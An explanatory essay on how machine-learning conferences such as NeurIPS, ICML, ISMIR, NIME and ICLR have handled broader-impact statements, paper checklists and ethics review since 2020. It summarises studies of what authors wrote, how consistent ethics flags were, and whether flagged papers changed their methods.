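In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a paper checklist, a set of questions about responsible research that authors answer when they submit. That year's program chairs announced it in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs had learned this from a survey of authors, a workshop on broader impacts, and conversations with researchers inside and outside the NeurIPS community.

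The checklist also covered topics such as reproducibility and research ethics. Its question on social impact, quoted by Ashurst and colleagues, was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors answered yes, no or "n/a", and could add a short justification or point to a section of the paper. The chairs wanted to place "minimal burden on authors" and assured them that an occasional "no" would not lead to rejection. They put the questions in the paper template so authors would see them while writing.

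Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised that limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for social impacts first. This was optional, and a team that answered "no" could use the whole extra page for experiments or proofs. To offset this, the chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about harms rather than punish them.

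### What are the rules in 2026?

NeurIPS has kept this arrangement. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors do not need a section called "broader impacts", but they should still consider negative impacts and fit any discussion within the page limit, which is still nine pages. According to its checklist guidelines, NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, but generally does not reject a paper for a "no" or "n/a" answer. It now publishes the checklist with every accepted paper, whereas in 2021 authors could leave it out of the final version.

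NeurIPS asks only about negative impacts on its guidelines page, but question 10 in the template that authors fill in is whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) answered "N/A" for *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, a theoretical paper on why large neural networks work well on new data. They explained that their work was foundational and that they knew of no direct path from it to a specific impact.

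That answer follows the guidance closely. NeurIPS asks authors to point out any direct path to a harmful application, so a team that improves image generators might mention faked pictures. A team with a general algorithm for training neural networks need not mention that the algorithm could help someone build such a generator faster. This guidance is clearer than the 2020 exemption for general work. Authors who answer "no" or "N/A" are also now supposed to explain why.

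The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the field's largest conferences, has a rule much closer to the one NeurIPS dropped. Its 2026 call for papers requires a separate statement of "potential broader impact", in almost the same words that NeurIPS used in 2020, and excludes the statement from the page count. The call also links to writing advice from 2020. But where the impacts are well established in the field, authors may copy a ready-made statement that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

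| | NeurIPS 2020 | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What every paper needs | A separate statement | An answer on the checklist | A separate statement |
| Does discussing impacts use up the page limit? | No | Yes | No |
| Easiest permitted answer | "Not applicable", or a ready-made denial for theory | "N/A" with a short reason | A ready-made text |
| Main guidance | Sentence openings and links to advice | Detailed notes on the question and a code of ethics | A list of ethical risks and a link to 2020 advice |

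Both conferences have improved on the 2020 guidance. ICML's *Research Ethics*, for example, tells authors to discuss risks directly associated with their methods, data or applications, but excuses them from covering every speculative use of a general method. It also tells authors to address any copyrighted material in their datasets in the impact statement.

The incentives are hardly better. ICML lets many authors meet the requirement by copying two sentences, and NeurIPS authors who want to say more must give up space in their papers. The main pressure on ICML authors is a warning that ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone flags the paper. NeurIPS still tells reviewers to reward candour, but offers no score or prize for it.

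ICML has also begun publishing the original submission and reviews alongside each accepted paper, so researchers will be able to compare the statement reviewers read with the final one. They could not do this with the 2020 collection.

### What did authors write once they had a choice?

Liu and colleagues searched the papers published at NeurIPS in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found 768 with a statement, about a third of the total. They read a dozen of the other 1,566 and found no discussion that the search had missed. A sample that small could easily fail to reveal a few hundred missed papers, so the true share may be higher, though probably still below half.

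They then read 231 of the statements, chosen at random, to see whether authors thought they could do anything about the harms and whose job it was. The conference's ethics guidelines asked authors to discuss ways to reduce harms, but only 26 statements (11%) proposed one, and five (2.2%) described one that the authors had carried out. One of these five teams worried about the energy needed to train large models and supplied an approximate algorithm that needed much less computation.

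More often, authors attributed the risk to something outside their own work. In 33 statements (14%) they pointed to malicious users, and in 41 (18%) to people who might use the method in the wrong setting. Some asked practitioners to take "care" or left the problem to future research. Others noted that their whole subfield shared the problem. A team working on clustering, which sorts data into groups, acknowledged that clustering methods can have problems with fairness and privacy but did not expect its own paper to add new ones. This may well be true, but every team in the subfield can make the same argument, so none of them has to deal with the problem.

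Liu and colleagues suspect that writing such statements could strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences are out of their hands. Testing this would require asking the researchers. Researchers still discussed benefits in 84 of the statements (36%), even though NeurIPS had asked only about harms. This makes it less likely that researchers in 2020 stressed benefits merely because they had misread the instructions.

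Music research allows a rough comparison between optional and mandatory statements. In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined papers from ISMIR, a conference on the computer analysis of music. In 2024, ISMIR offered an optional extra page for ethics, and 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it. Six of the 37 statements only reported that an ethics board had approved the study, and two others didn't discuss any harm. The other 29 discussed harms, most often copyright infringement (13 statements) or the loss of work for musicians and sound engineers (8).

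The extra page at ISMIR took no space from the rest of the paper, yet authors used it no more often than NeurIPS authors wrote statements in 2021, when space was scarce. So a shortage of space is probably not the main reason researchers skip an optional statement.

NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires ethics statements. Barnett and colleagues found them in 49 of the 50 papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI, machine learning or neural networks. Many were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the conference's guidelines, and few discussed more than funding and participant recruitment.

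The two conferences had asked for different things, so this is weak evidence that a mandate produces boilerplate. ISMIR wanted more discussion of ethical considerations. NIME asked about funding, conflicts of interest, informed consent and animal welfare, so an author who wrote about funding had done what it asked. Beyond those topics, it made only a vague request for anything else that "helps ethically situate your research".

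The fields differ too. Many NIME authors build an instrument for a particular musician, sometimes using their own recordings as data, and they often discuss ethics elsewhere in the paper. ISMIR authors more often build general models and datasets, for which copyright is an obvious concern. Barnett and colleagues also don't count how many NIME statements were substantive. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a conference should make statements mandatory. It fits the lesson about guidance better, since NIME authors wrote about what the conference had listed.

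Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, and only two of these statements discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 substantive statements at ISMIR. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may be wary of even acknowledging the subject. The numbers are small, and they picked nine of the 25 papers themselves, but one would expect this kind of omission if legal liability affects what researchers write.

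They want audio conferences to require a page on ethics, show authors good examples, and perhaps collect the statements a week before the papers. They also want NeurIPS to reconsider its checklist, which they call "long and tedious" and believe teaches researchers that ethics is about bureaucracy.

### How reliable are ethics flags?

NeurIPS asked less of authors in 2021 but expanded its ethics review. The organisers recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them every flagged paper, not just those with strong technical reviews as in 2020. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers on the condition that their authors fix an ethical problem, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one because its authors could not realistically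 make the necessary changes before the final deadline.

In 97% of cases, only one of a paper's reviewers had flagged it. An experiment that year gives a better measure of how consistent the flags were, because two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. If they had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on less than one on average, so the flags were not entirely random. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time.

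Some flags were mistaken. Among the papers that two ethics reviewers assessed, both saw no ethical issue in about 35%, and they disagreed about another 26%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers because the results were poorly presented. Reviewers also missed problems. Late in the process, the program chairs ran keyword searches and found unflagged papers on surveillance and others that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

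Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, report similar trouble a year later. Reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track but chose no category of concern for 115 of them. The organisers checked those 115 by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103.

Ethics reviewers also struggled to judge a paper without reading all of it, and they did not have time to do that. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the pointers in the checklist "were not enough" and that designated sections on limitations and negative impacts make the job easier, although a reviewer may still need to read the whole paper. Four of the six people who signed this assessment were the program chairs who had dropped the separate section, a change that gave authors more flexibility but made the ethics reviewers' work harder.

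The ethics review created the discussion between authors and outside experts that Ashurst and colleagues wanted. Liu and colleagues studied all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. The reviewers asked authors to add something in 64 reviews (67%) and to remove something in only six. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and whenever they addressed a suggestion, they were open to adopting at least part of it. One team promised to replace a withdrawn dataset of tiny images, which it had used only because an earlier paper had.

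These authors were probably more cooperative than most. Reviews of rejected papers became public only if the authors agreed, so the sample consists largely of accepted papers. Bengio and colleagues report that authors replied to 31% of all 452 ethics reviews, compared with 58% in Liu and colleagues' sample. All the authors also made their promises before the conference decided whether to accept their papers.

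### Do authors change their research after a flag?

Nishi and colleagues followed flagged papers after the reviewers had lost this leverage. They used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those for rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of those papers, which often had new titles or co-authors, and kept 446 matches after reading both versions of each. They then located the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

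| Change related to the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In rhetorical changes, authors revised their claims, limitations or discussion of harms, but not the technical work. Changes to methods could involve data, models or experiments, and changes to procedures could involve consent, data access or oversight. In the 76 papers (17%) with changes to methods or procedures, authors had, for example, added safety tests, removed information that identified people, or obtained approval from an ethics board.

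Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 cases to find out why so few papers changed. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions, but left these out of the later version. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and the others discussed technical matters.

Three of the 25 invited researchers agreed to an interview. One described reviews as "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to a "coin flip". The third accepted some criticisms as "fair points" but thought the central one concerned presentation. Even so, that researcher's team did substantial new work, recruiting 5,000 people to relabel its data as well as cutting the disputed material.

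Nishi and colleagues conclude that authors more readily change what they publish than what they study or build. The 17% figure may look worse than it is, partly because an author has no reason to change a method in response to a mistaken flag. If 35% of the ICLR flags were mistaken, as at NeurIPS in 2021, and all 76 changes were made in response to valid flags, the share of valid flags that led to a change would be 26%. Counting only the roughly 39% of flags where neither ethics reviewer considered the paper free of issues would raise the share to 44%. Most authors would still have left their methods and procedures unchanged, but by a much smaller margin.

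A rhetorical change may also be what the reviewer wanted. In 2021, NeurIPS ethics reviewers often recommended only that authors discuss a risk. If an author did so after an ICLR flag, the paper would count among the 153 even though the flag had worked. Just over half of the 446 papers changed in some way related to the concern.

The sample also leaves out 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. Some of their authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be the largest change. Others had probably not had time to publish a new version, since 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged papers were from 2026. The study excludes flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes while the reviewers still had some influence.

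The effect of flags could also look larger than it is because the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers. Without one, nobody can tell how many of the 76 teams would have made the same changes anyway, and three interviews are too few to settle this. The study shows that most authors who resubmit a flagged paper keep the criticised methods, but not how often the criticism deserved a different response. The finding that they keep these methods fits the lesson about incentives, because authors made concessions while reviewers could still affect the decision and often dropped them afterwards.

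### Would earlier or more persistent review help?

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag and say whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern afresh. Technical reviewers and area chairs would not see the earlier review, its scores or the name of the earlier conference. This restriction matters because NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a resubmitted paper's earlier reviews, which could reveal its authors.

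The proposal would stop authors from escaping a valid concern by submitting to another conference, where new reviewers would probably miss it. But mistaken flags would follow papers too, and honest authors would face more scrutiny than those who kept quiet. A conference could check a paper's history at ICLR, where reviews are public. It could not easily do so for NeurIPS or ICML, which publish rejected papers only if the authors agree.

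Disclosure would still come after authors had finished the research. Nishi and colleagues therefore also suggest an ethics review before the full submission, while authors can still change how they collect data or design experiments. The NeurIPS chairs rejected only one paper on ethical grounds in 2021, and they did so because the remedy would have taken too long, which supports the case for an earlier review.

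The main objection is the amount of work. In 2021, each ethics reviewer had four or five papers to review. If the same 105 people had provided two reviews for every submission, each would have had about 174 papers. A conference could limit early review to projects that collect data about people or build tools that could obviously be misused, but authors would then have to recognise these risks themselves.

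Universities and companies are better placed than conferences to step in early, because a conference sees a project only once it is finished. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched ethics reviews that influence whether projects are approved, and had cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. A company's reviewers could stop a project early, but they would work for the organisation that hoped to profit from it.
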